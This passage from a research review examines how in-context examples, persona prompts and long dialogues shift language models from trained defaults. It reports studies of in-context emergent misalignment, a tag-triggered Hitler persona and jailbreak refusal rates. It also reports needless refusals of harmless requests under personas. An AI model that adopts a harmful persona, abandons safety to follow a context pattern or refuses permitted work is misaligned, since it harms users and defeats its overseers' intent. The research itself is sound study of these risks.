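The examples may have carried as much weight after the fifth epoch as after the second. Further training may instead have moved the model's starting point too far for the same evidence to bring it back. In the belief formula, contrary evidence worth three units of log odds lowers a probability of 0.71 to 0.11, but one of 0.99 only to 0.83. The authors attribute the result to a shift in the starting point, though a drop in the weight of each example would look similar.

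After one or two epochs, adding four or eight contrary examples made the Hitler identity more likely. The authors think the examples' question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data enough to trigger the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

One model was fine-tuned to identify as Hitler only when it saw a tag. Adding tagged examples that reminded the model it is an AI reduced how often it did so from 60% to 0%, but adding untagged ones raised the rate to 72%. Such reminders can therefore strengthen a hidden persona if they lack the tag that triggers it.

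Reversal was easier in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026). Between 2 and 32 well-behaved examples, from the same domain as the test questions, almost eliminated a misbehaviour that had appeared after fine-tuning, except in Llama-3-8B on a task about gender equality. An instruction to pay attention to context reduced misbehaviour by up to six percentage points on a privacy task but increased it on some others. Berczi and colleagues set a harder test by using facts about being an AI to restore good answers about power, gender and philosophy.

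### Bad advice and misconceptions

The prompts in the biographical experiments contained no bad behaviour. Other researchers have put examples of bad behaviour in the prompt and checked whether the model also behaved badly when answering harmless questions on other subjects. They started from emergent misalignment, the wider bad behaviour that appeared in the model trained to write insecure code. The researchers who discovered it also put examples of insecure code in the prompt, but GPT-4o showed no emergent misalignment even with 256 of them.

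Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tried again with other kinds of examples and eleven newer models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. Each prompt contained 16 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, followed by one of 48 open-ended questions. The researchers left out any question on the same subject as the examples. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers with alignment scores below 30 as misaligned.

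With these examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, Grok 4 gave them 6% of the time, and two Qwen models never did. Without examples, only one answer across all the models was flagged as misaligned. In that answer, Gemini 3 Pro suggested legal but unfriendly ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn.

Examples can produce misalignment without recommending anything dangerous. The researchers also used false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, after removing any that could cause direct harm. One answer repeated the myth that red capes anger bulls. Sixteen such answers produced misalignment in eight of nine models, at a rate of 24% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across both experiments, the models that showed the effect gave misaligned answers roughly 1% to 24% of the time.

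These figures are probably too low. When two of the authors checked 136 answers by hand, GPT-4o had missed more than a third of the answers they considered misaligned and had raised almost no false alarms.

The researchers tested two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, with 2 to 32 false answers. The misalignment rate rose with the number of examples in both models, more steeply in Gemini. Two examples were sometimes enough to produce a misaligned response. After one false answer about matadors and another about how much of the brain people use, Gemini advised a user who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

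Gemini's rate also depended on the share of examples that were false. It fell from 24% when all of them were false to 8% when a quarter were true, and to under 2% when half were true. A context with a few errors is therefore much less risky than one in which every answer is wrong, although the rate stayed above zero even when only one example in eight was false.

Larger models weren't safer. In nine comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model's rate was clearly higher in five, similar in three, and clearly lower in one. There is also no sign that reasoning before answering protected the models. With false answers as examples, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 1.8% without reasoning and 4.5% with it, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 12.8% without and 15.9% with. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so reasoning may have made no difference.

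### Why insecure code did nothing

Afonin and colleagues repeated the insecure-code test with 64 examples in four Gemini and Qwen models and also found no misalignment. They suspect the format was wrong, because the examples were code while the test questions called for ordinary prose. When a user asked for help with a hangover, Qwen3 Max replied with the beginning of a web application.

In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) offers another explanation, that GPT-4o wasn't capable enough to pick up the connection. Abram showed three Claude models five examples of an assistant being asked to think of a number and answering with one that has some cultural meaning. Each model then chose 20 guests for a dinner party. When the examples used numbers that extremists use as codes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 occasionally invited only Nazi leaders. The larger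 Opus 4.6 shifted towards darker figures less than Sonnet did, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 didn't shift at all.

These results aren't strong evidence that a model's capability explains how much it changes, because GPT-4o wasn't in the experiment and the most capable Claude model changed less than the middle one. They do show how much the format of the examples can matter. Lucky numbers also made Sonnet's guest lists darker, and after examples made of nonsense words, Sonnet answered the dinner question with nonsense about 40% of the time. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore be the model imitating an odd format.

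### Inferring a character or following the context

Berczi and colleagues explain their results as the models inferring a character, and add that the models usually seem to realise they are playing a part. The same explanation could apply to bad advice, because a person who recommends betting a child's education fund on cryptocurrency is probably reckless about other things too.

Afonin and colleagues propose that models learn in training both to give safe answers and to continue the pattern in the context, and that these two can conflict. On this view, a model can recognise that an answer is harmful and still give it because it fits the examples. To test this, they added a brief instruction at the start of the prompt to prioritise either safety or the context. The table shows how often four models gave misaligned answers after a prompt with 16 misconceptions as examples.

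| Model | No instruction | Prioritise safety | Prioritise context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

The safety instruction lowered the rate in all four models, and the context instruction raised it in every model except Grok 4. In Gemini, two words undid nearly all the effect of 16 examples, so the instruction is an easy defence to add.

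But both explanations predict the changes in the table, so the test doesn't decide between them. If the examples had led the model to infer a reckless character, an instruction to put safety first would be evidence against that character, and an instruction to follow the context would be a request to keep playing it.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Afonin and colleagues examined 264 pieces of reasoning that led to misaligned answers, and 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, a strong swimmer with no diving experience planned to try out a friend's scuba equipment in the ocean. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that safety warnings would break the pattern, then answered that nothing bad would happen. This fits the conflict account well, but a model playing a reckless character could also mention the danger in its reasoning.

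The biographical results distinguish between the two accounts. Facts about Hitler's tastes and habits contain no harmful pattern for the model to continue, and equally harmless facts about Gandhi produce safe answers. Following the context can explain the difference only if the model has also worked out whom the context describes. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* also supports this, using prompts that contained nonsensical questions with yes-or-no answers reflecting an earlier persona. Only the answers varied, yet models inferred the persona from them and acted on it when answering questions about safety.

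The effect also depends on the kind of falsehood. Conspiracy theories produced misaligned answers 33% of the time in Gemini 3 Pro and 13% in Grok 4, while logical falsehoods, such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive, produced them 3% and 0% of the time. If the models were only following a rule to be wrong, both kinds should have produced misaligned answers. People who believe conspiracy theories are a familiar type, but hardly anyone denies that positive numbers are positive. Afonin and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative because the categories overlap.

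The evidence that a character is involved is more direct for fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located a set of persona-related directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning on bad data. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But that experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that examples in a prompt work through the same directions.

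Models also follow false examples when there is no obvious character to infer. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 test questions around false theories in subjects such as physics, chemistry and history. Each prompt hinted that the theory was somebody's personal idea or had no support, gave worked examples based on it, and then asked a question about the real world. Counting only answers that matched either the truth or the theory, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of six leading models, giving the true answer 55% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, at 14%. In base models from the Qwen3 family, removing the examples raised the share of true answers by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 for removing the statement of the theory. Larger Qwen3 models were generally better at learning from examples but slightly worse at rejecting false ones,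 which may help explain why size gave little protection against bad advice.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different steps. The character the model infers from the examples would determine what it would say if it followed them, and the conflict between safety and context would determine whether it follows them. Biographical facts about a harmless person create no conflict, so the model can adopt the identity completely and still give safe answers. Bad advice creates a conflict every time, which could be why even the most susceptible model resisted it in about three answers out of four.

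An experiment could test this combination by giving a model the priority instructions together with biographical facts. If an instruction to put safety first stopped the model from giving Hitler's opinions but still let it answer as Curie, safety training would be acting on the content of the answers. If the model went back to answering as the Assistant in both cases, the instruction would be restoring the default character.

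## Short and long written persona descriptions

A two-sentence system prompt can produce an identity more reliably than 32 biographical facts, but that doesn't mean two pages would do more than two sentences. The direct test is to describe the same persona briefly and at length and compare the results. Most experiments of this kind have measured accuracy, refusals, or how well models imitate survey respondents. Few have used characters whose values clash with the Assistant's, which limits what they can show about overriding trained defaults.

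### One persona at three lengths

For *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, researchers at the University of Southern California tested twelve personas on six open models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer. The other four, including a critic and a safety monitor, were defined by how they behave. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each description at three lengths (about 5, 75 and 150 tokens). The shortest mathematician prompt is "You are a mathematician." The longest lists eight branches of mathematics, warns against sign errors and tells the model that accuracy is its highest value.

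The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They measured refusals on several sets of harmful requests, including JailbreakBench, whose prompts use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's training.

| Description | MMLU accuracy, expert personas | JailbreakBench refusals, safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| Shortest | 68.0% | about 62% |
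| Longest | 66.3% | 70.9% |

These figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B, because they nearly match that model's scores in the paper's full results. Accuracy falls by 3.6 points with the first five tokens and by another 1.7 with the next 145, for a total of 5.3. In the full results, Qwen2.5-7B also scores 69.0% with an expert persona matched to the subject, higher than either persona score in the table. A difference of a point or two between lengths is therefore weak evidence that length matters.

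The JailbreakBench test had 79 prompts, so its percentages correspond to 42, 49 and 56 refusals. The seven extra refusals from the longest description are weak evidence that length matters, although the total rise of 14 is harder to attribute to chance. On HarmBench, which had 400 prompts, the safety persona raised Qwen's refusals by less, from 62.0% to 66.8%.

More persona description lowered accuracy but increased refusals. Both are part of the model's trained default, so persona text doesn't simply weaken the effects of training. The model already tends to refuse harmful requests, and describing it as a safety monitor, which looks for reasons to turn requests down, reinforces that tendency.

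The drop in accuracy with expert personas is odder, because the long mathematician prompt asks for accuracy. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling at least three with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes as a mathematician. The model can't have made this mistake to stay in character, as it might when playing a sea captain who doesn't know about vitamin C. The paper suggests that persona text activates the model's tendency to follow instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

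So neither column shows an override. The safety monitor's role fits the model's default tendencies, and the expert's role is to be right. In both columns, the description strengthens or weakens a trained habit, depending on the habit and on what the role requires.

A persona can also only change a refusal habit that the model already has. Two of the six models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which removed most of the refusal behavior of the models they started from. They refused almost nothing under any persona, including the safety monitor.

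### Accuracy in other models

The loss of accuracy varies too much between models to count as systematic. In the same study, expert personas lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 1.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 22 points. Llama's score on the social-science questions fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only forgotten the facts would score about 25%, so the persona may also have made Llama favour particular answer letters.

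Personas reduce accuracy less in larger commercial models. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. No expert persona improved accuracy on the science questions, and on the other questions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash became more accurate.

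Ignorant personas had clearer effects. Telling OpenAI's o4-mini that it was a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese lowered its science score each time, though the wrong answers may be accurate portrayals of the character. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the ground that it lacked the expertise. A very short description was enough to replace the model's default behavior with what the character would do. But the effects were inconsistent, and the young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by about ten percentage points.

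*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona can make a model perform worse. The researchers tested nine open models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. The researchers also tested personas that consisted only of a name or a favourite colour, which should have no effect on a mathematics problem. For each task, they compared the worst of the twelve names, or of the six colours, with no persona. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

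Picking the worst name exaggerates the typical effect, but a separate analysis of all the names and colours also found a significant average loss. This loss makes it harder to compare short descriptions with long ones. A page about the ship's captain includes his name, home port and dozens of other details, any of which might shift the model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to how fully the page describes him.

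Luz de Araujo and colleagues also varied how detailed the persona was while keeping its length almost the same. For a question about the ancient world, the persona might be an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilisation. Each step towards a narrower field raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points on average. A more specific description can therefore affect accuracy without being much longer, though the effect here was small.

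The researchers then tested three prompts meant to control these effects. One told the model that its answers should reflect relevant expertise and that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect their quality. The other two had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer in character, and one of them also included those rules. All three prompts made the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, less sensitive to irrelevant details, but they tended to worsen the problem in smaller models. Under the ordinary persona prompt, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

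### When more attributes make personas more alike

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* tested whether a fuller description makes each simulated person more distinct, as many people who use models to simulate survey respondents or customers assume. The first personas had only an age and a gender. Later versions added education, then a decision-making style, then a personal background. Each persona answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes, and the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over its answers. They then measured the distances between the personas' averages.

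In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas' activations fell from 14.4 with age and gender to 5.9 with all five attributes. The paper calls this "persona manifold collapse". The manifold is the region that the personas occupy among the model's possible internal states, and it shrinks as the descriptions get richer. For example, the activations for a young woman and an old man are far apart when the prompt gives only age and gender, but much closer when it also gives each an education, a decision style and a background.

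Adding new attributes caused the collapse. To test elaboration alone, the researchers expanded ten personas by roughly 1,200 to 1,500 tokens each without changing their attributes. They scored how closely the model's choices in moral dilemmas matched those of real people.

| Persona | Original description | Elaborated description |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Top 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Top 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
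| Middle 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Middle 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Middle 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Middle 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bottom 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Bottom 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Bottom 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Both columns average 0.67, and no score changed by more than 0.04. The best personas got slightly worse, and two of the worst got slightly better. Personas with extreme scores in one measurement tend to score closer to the average in the next, so these small changes may not be due to the added text.

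The result is good evidence that adding detail to a persona description doesn't make the persona more lifelike, but weaker evidence about whether the detail overrides the model's trained defaults. The score measures resemblance to human answers, and a model can move far from its defaults without becoming more like real people. For example, a model playing a captain might become harsher with every added paragraph and still be no more like actual captains.

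A second test kept the attributes fixed while the description grew from 12 tokens to 2,050. The personas predicted whether brands' social media posts would attract high or low engagement. Accuracy showed no trend as the description grew. It was 63.7% with 15 tokens, 53.8% with 1,080, 63.7% with 1,570 and 58.8% with 2,050. The choice of attributes made more difference than length. Personas with only an age and a gender averaged 61.8% across three industries, while detailed customer profiles averaged 52.7% or 50.7%, depending on how the researchers built them.

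### Varied words and varied opinions

Developers also use detailed personas to get more varied text from a model, often as training data for other models. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether the detail helps. They took 100 personas from a large public collection and cut each down to its first clause, so a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers became a PR manager. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 then answered 100 creative-writing prompts as each version.

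Kambhatla and colleagues found that fine-grained personas did not produce noticeably more varied text than coarse ones. One measure was how much the answers could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. The compression ratio was 2.71 for both versions in Llama, and 2.27 against 2.30 in DeepSeek. The content of the answers also overlapped heavily. The two versions' answers became more alike as the writing task became more detailed, which the researchers take to mean that detailed instructions override the persona. However, the two versions differed by only part of a sentence, so the experiment can't show how a page of biography would affect the answers.

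*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) covered a wider range of detail, describing the same 20 people at five levels. The first level gave no persona. The second gave an occupation in one sentence, and the third added a name, age, race, gender and location. The fourth added facts such as income, religion and politics, for a total of about 60 words. The fifth added a life story of roughly 150 words. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, and Yao measured how much the opinions in their answers varied.

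In most models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding basic demographic facts reduced variety in three models, and the further facts at the fourth level had almost no effect. The life story then raised variety somewhat in all seven models. Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a broad range of associations, while a list of demographic facts may narrow them to a stereotype.

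The large first step and small later ones resemble the MMLU result, but the spread of opinions only indirectly shows how far the model has moved from its default. If 20 detailed personas all moved the model far from its default in the same direction, the spread would still be small.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the distribution of simulated personality scores closer to human norms. It attributes many known faults of simulated people, including bias and lack of diversity, to descriptions with too little detail. However, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found no systematic improvement from detailed personas when models simulated people's preferences between designs. With detailed personas, the simulated answers differed from real ones in 46% of tasks, about as often as in the baseline.

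The two results may differ because of what the detail covered. A life story contains a lot of information about how sociable or anxious someone is, which personality questionnaires measure, but much less about which of two page layouts that person would prefer. If so, the number of relevant facts in a description should predict its effect better than its length does.

### Detail that a model writes

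Long descriptions take time to write, so researchers often have a model write them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects simulated opinions by comparing four kinds of persona, each with more model-written content than the last. The simplest came from US census data and gave only age, sex, race and state. For the second kind, a model chose details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. For the third, it also filled in subjective details such as political views and leisure interests in its own words. For the fourth, the model wrote a free description.

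The researchers had these personas vote in simulated presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes, the census personas came closest to the real 2024 result. As the personas included more model-written content, their votes moved steadily left until the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, even though the real results were presumably in the training data. The richer personas also preferred a more expensive but environmentally friendly car, liberal arts degrees over science degrees, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

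One explanation is that models bring their own leanings into the persona when they write the added detail. Yi-34B, an exception, leaned strongly to the right in its simulation of the 2020 election, which supports this explanation because it shows that the direction depends on the model. Some of the bias must also be in the descriptions, because it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

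But Li and colleagues infer the link to each model's leanings and don't measure those leanings separately. The tone of the descriptions could also explain the drift. It became more positive as the model wrote more, with words such as "love", "proud" and "community" common and hardship largely missing. Some of the drift could have a simpler cause. The model filled in the person's politics in the third kind of persona, so if it made too many of them Democrats, it would get too many Democratic votes.

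A longer persona description can bring a model's answers closer to what it would have said anyway, which is a problem for the idea that richer personas override the default. For example, a captain the Assistant describes at length may turn out kinder to his crew than a captain described only by his rank and ship.

### Training can increase the effect of a persona

Zhou and colleagues found that post-training can strengthen the effect of persona prompts. Before and after this training, they measured how much each persona attribute changed the log odds between two possible answers.

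In OLMo-3, instruction fine-tuning increased the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank in all three question types. Across the seven pairs of models, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size, so training made at least one model less responsive. The experiments don't identify the cause of these changes.

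Teaching a model to follow instructions should make it more responsive to persona prompts, because a persona prompt is an instruction. The training that establishes the Assistant persona can therefore also make it easier to prompt the model into adopting a different persona, although some reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that persona prompts reduced accuracy and increased refusals the most in models whose training put the most weight on system prompts.

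A model that responds more to personas can be worse at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of eight models on US survey questions, and the version most sensitive to personas was always a trained one. In six of the eight comparisons, it was also the worse match to human answers. Correcting how confident the models were removed most of that disadvantage, but they still got the direction of a difference between two human groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

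The extra responsiveness may apply mainly to short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues also inserted single traits into full profiles. In base models, a trait in a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. They couldn't tell whether the other facts, the added length or the trait's position caused the drop.

The distances between persona activations in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* support the same conclusion. When personas specified only age and gender, they were 1.6 to 1.9 times as far apart in three instruction-tuned models as in their base versions. When they specified all five attributes, the ratios were between 0.99 and 1.14. Activations in differently trained models aren't strictly on the same scale, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, instruction tuning increases the effect of a short persona description, but most of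 that increase disappears when the description is detailed.

### Separating length from content

A long description usually differs from a short one in content as well as length. The shortest safety-monitor prompt is just "You are a safety monitor." The longest adds instructions to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, explain concerns and suggest safer alternatives. The additional refusals may come from these instructions, which would probably increase refusals without any persona. The longest mathematician prompt also adds rules about checking calculations, so the MMLU comparison has the same weakness.

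Length alone can affect performance, but the effects appear in prompts much longer than a persona description. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted blank space into prompts for two small open models. With 30,000 tokens of it, performance fell by at least 7% on every task and by as much as 48% on one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that the effect depends on the kind of padding. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

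These results make length an unlikely cause of the accuracy lost to expert personas. Thousands of tokens of neutral text lowered a smaller model's accuracy by 1.6 points, so length alone shouldn't explain a 3.6-point drop from a five-token persona. The cause must be the persona's content or the presence of a persona at all. Length is a more plausible explanation for losses from personas that run to many pages.

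Answer length also needs checking, because personas tend to make models write more. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes expert personas adding caveats, specialist terms and recommendations, and concludes that they change a model's behaviour more reliably than they improve its capability. A judge might mistake a longer answer for a more expert one, and a longer answer also gives the model more chances to break a rule. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a persona cut the odds that an answer met a given requirement to about an eighth, but adjusting for answer length barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.124 to 0.127.

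A clean test would vary length and content independently. For the ship's captain, it needs at least four descriptions:

| | Few facts | Many facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One sentence with his rank, ship and year | A compressed list of twenty facts |
| Long | The same sentence, padded with neutral text | A page of prose with the same twenty facts |

If the two long versions changed the model's behaviour equally and the two short ones did not, the cause would be length. If the two versions with many facts changed it equally, the cause would be content. The page of prose might do more than the list of the same facts, which would suggest that narrative has its own effect. None of the versions should tell the model how to behave, since an instruction to be harsh, for example, would mix a command with the biography.

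A comparison of short and long descriptions would also have to keep the model, the questions, the position of the description in the prompt and the instructions around it fixed. The condition without a persona needs care too, because Qwen2.5-7B refused 55.7% of the JailbreakBench prompts with its standard system prompt and 53.2% with an empty one. The comparison with the safety monitor used the lower figure. Either people or several models with different leanings should write the descriptions, and each version should come in several wordings and with several names. Otherwise, a difference between one short prompt and one long prompt could come from an incidental detail, such as a favourite colour, rather than from length.

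The questions must also be ones that the captain and the Assistant would answer differently, such as whether to flog a sailor for sleeping on watch. Each answer should get two separate scores, one for how far it moves from the model's answer without a persona and one for how well it suits a captain of 1850. The length test in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* comes closest to this design because it held the attributes fixed. But its personas had to predict the popularity of advertising posts, and a persona has little reason to disagree with the Assistant on that task.

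## Personas over a hundred rounds of conversation

In a conversation, the persona prompt stays the same while questions and replies accumulate after it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play characters for more than 100 rounds. As the conversations got longer, the models sounded less like the characters and refused more harmful requests. The increase in refusals suggests that more context doesn't simply weaken trained defaults.

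### One dialogue cut at ten points

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, which range from 4 to 49 billion parameters. The eight characters came from films, books and television, and included the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the clueless manager in *The Office*. Each system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI. As a baseline, each model also had the same conversations with no persona.

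There were two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 user messages. In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, work, values and favourite books. In the task dialogues, the messages came from real chatbot users who wanted things like a shortbread recipe, a plan for four days in Lyon or an explanation of how kidneys work.

The researchers used a method they call dialogue conditioning, because running a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have cost too much. They saved each dialogue and cut it at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to after the last. At each cut, they added a test question and recorded the answer. For example, they might ask the model playing Lestat about killing a neighbour, first with no preceding dialogue, then after 11 rounds, after 22, and so on. The persona prompt and the test question stay the same, so any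 change in the answer comes from the dialogue between them.

Another language model scored most of the answers. One of the authors checked 50 of its judgments on each kind of test and agreed with 98% of those about refusals, but only 58% of those about how well the tested model followed general instructions. The refusal results are therefore much more reliable than the instruction-following results.

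### How the characters faded

| Measure | Interviews | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Style, knowledge and staying in character | Clearly worse only in the last rounds | Worse from round 7 onwards |
| Personality scores | Moved towards the baseline | Moved closer still to the baseline |
| Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise | Got worse | Got worse |
| Following general instructions | Improved to the baseline's level | Improved, then got worse |
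| Refusals of unsafe requests | Rose more | Rose less |
| Refusals of safe requests | Rose | Fell |

The wording of the answers also changed. At the start, some word patterns distinguished a persona's answers from the baseline's, such as "magnificent" for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and "as an AI" for the baseline. By the last round, the number of these patterns had fallen by 41%. Together with the personality scores, this is good evidence that the models were returning to their defaults and not just becoming erratic.

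Each model's longest dialogue had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within its context limit, so the persona prompt still fit. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some of it.

Some of the convergence came from changes in the baseline. In one test, the model had to obey precise constraints, such as using four different conjunctions. The baseline models got worse at this over long task dialogues until they were about as inaccurate as the models with personas. The default can also shift in emotional conversations, where Lu and colleagues found that models with no persona drift away from the Assistant.

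### Why refusals rose

At the start of the conversation, models with a persona complied with more unsafe requests than the baseline did. When asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, wrote admiringly about well-aimed blows. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused outright. Averaged over models and characters, refusals of unsafe requests rose in both kinds of dialogue until they matched or exceeded the baseline's.

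A paragraph of persona description immediately weakened the refusal habit, but tens of thousands of tokens of further context restored it. This is evidence against the claim that more context weakens defaults.

The results from these long conversations don't refute the claim that a richer persona means weaker defaults, because the persona description never grew. By the end of a 60,000-token dialogue, the description made up less than 1% of the text. In the task dialogues, most of the text added in later rounds had nothing to do with the character.

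The interviews are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because the added text was in character and gave the model up to 102 of Lestat's answers to learn from. If each answer counted as a shot, as in the belief formula, the persona should have grown stronger. It lasted longer than in the task dialogues but still faded, and refusals of unsafe requests rose even more.

This may be because the interviewer asked about favourite foods, gratitude and ideal holidays. A hundred answers to such questions show how Lestat talks but, unlike the examples in a many-shot jailbreak, give little evidence that he would help someone commit murder. An interview in which Lestat described his crimes with relish might have had the opposite effect on refusals, but the researchers didn't try one.

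The interviews also show that fading characters can't fully explain the rise in refusals. If models refused more only because they had stopped playing Lestat or HAL, refusals should have risen most in the task dialogues, where the characters faded fastest, but they didn't.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models with a persona also refused more safe requests than the baseline did. These requests only sound dangerous, like a question about how to "kill" a Python script. The unnecessary refusals became more common as the interviews went on. When Gemma 3 27B played the witch Mary Sibley, it at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused. The increase isn't a return to the default, because the baseline refuses such requests less often.

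Some of the refusals were in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that Juno wasn't a Disney character's personal assistant and wouldn't hand out people's addresses anyway. The baseline explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world. Any explicit refusal counted, in character or not, so the rise in refusals during interviews may reflect both trained caution and the characters' unhelpfulness.

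Personas can cause needless refusals even without any conversation. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models refused 14.7% of the time on average when asked to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

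The models behind that average differed widely. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness questions with a persona and about 75% without one. Gemma 2 9B refused 13% with a persona and almost none without. Qwen2.5 32B never refused. Refusals also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one across models and tasks. A persona can therefore make a model refuse more often just by mentioning a subject that training has made sensitive, even if nothing about the character suggests caution.

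### Fewer chances to show the persona

A persona may fade for several reasons, the simplest being that the user stops asking questions that involve it. A model playing Lestat has less to say about the character when asked for a shortbread recipe than when asked about Lestat's childhood.

In some studies, personas fade substantially over a conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play students with symptoms of ADHD. Other models rated how strongly the symptoms showed in the conversation. Over nine rounds of open conversation about the school day, the ratings for students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale. When fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, they fell by only 0.1. The models' answers to a questionnaire about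 their own symptoms hardly changed in either condition, so in the open conversations they could still describe the persona accurately while showing less of it.

An earlier experiment by the same group, *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), found the same split in seven models over 18 turns. Ratings for strong symptoms fell by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 for GPT 5.1, with the other models in between. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) also found that models keep to a persona more consistently when tasks are more structured and when they have more context.

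In dialogue conditioning, *Persistent Personas?* uses the same test questions at every cut, so a lack of opportunity to show the persona can't explain its main results. Gaston answers the same questions about his life worse at round 102 than at round 0. A long run of tasks might still teach the model that the conversation is about getting things done, in which case the cause would be the content of the history rather than the demands of the current question.

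### Dilution or the model's own replies

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the persona description. Another possibility is that the model's own replies act as evidence, so that a shortbread recipe in the Assistant's ordinary voice makes later replies in that voice more likely. The saved dialogues can't separate these explanations, because every round adds both text after the persona prompt and another reply by the model.

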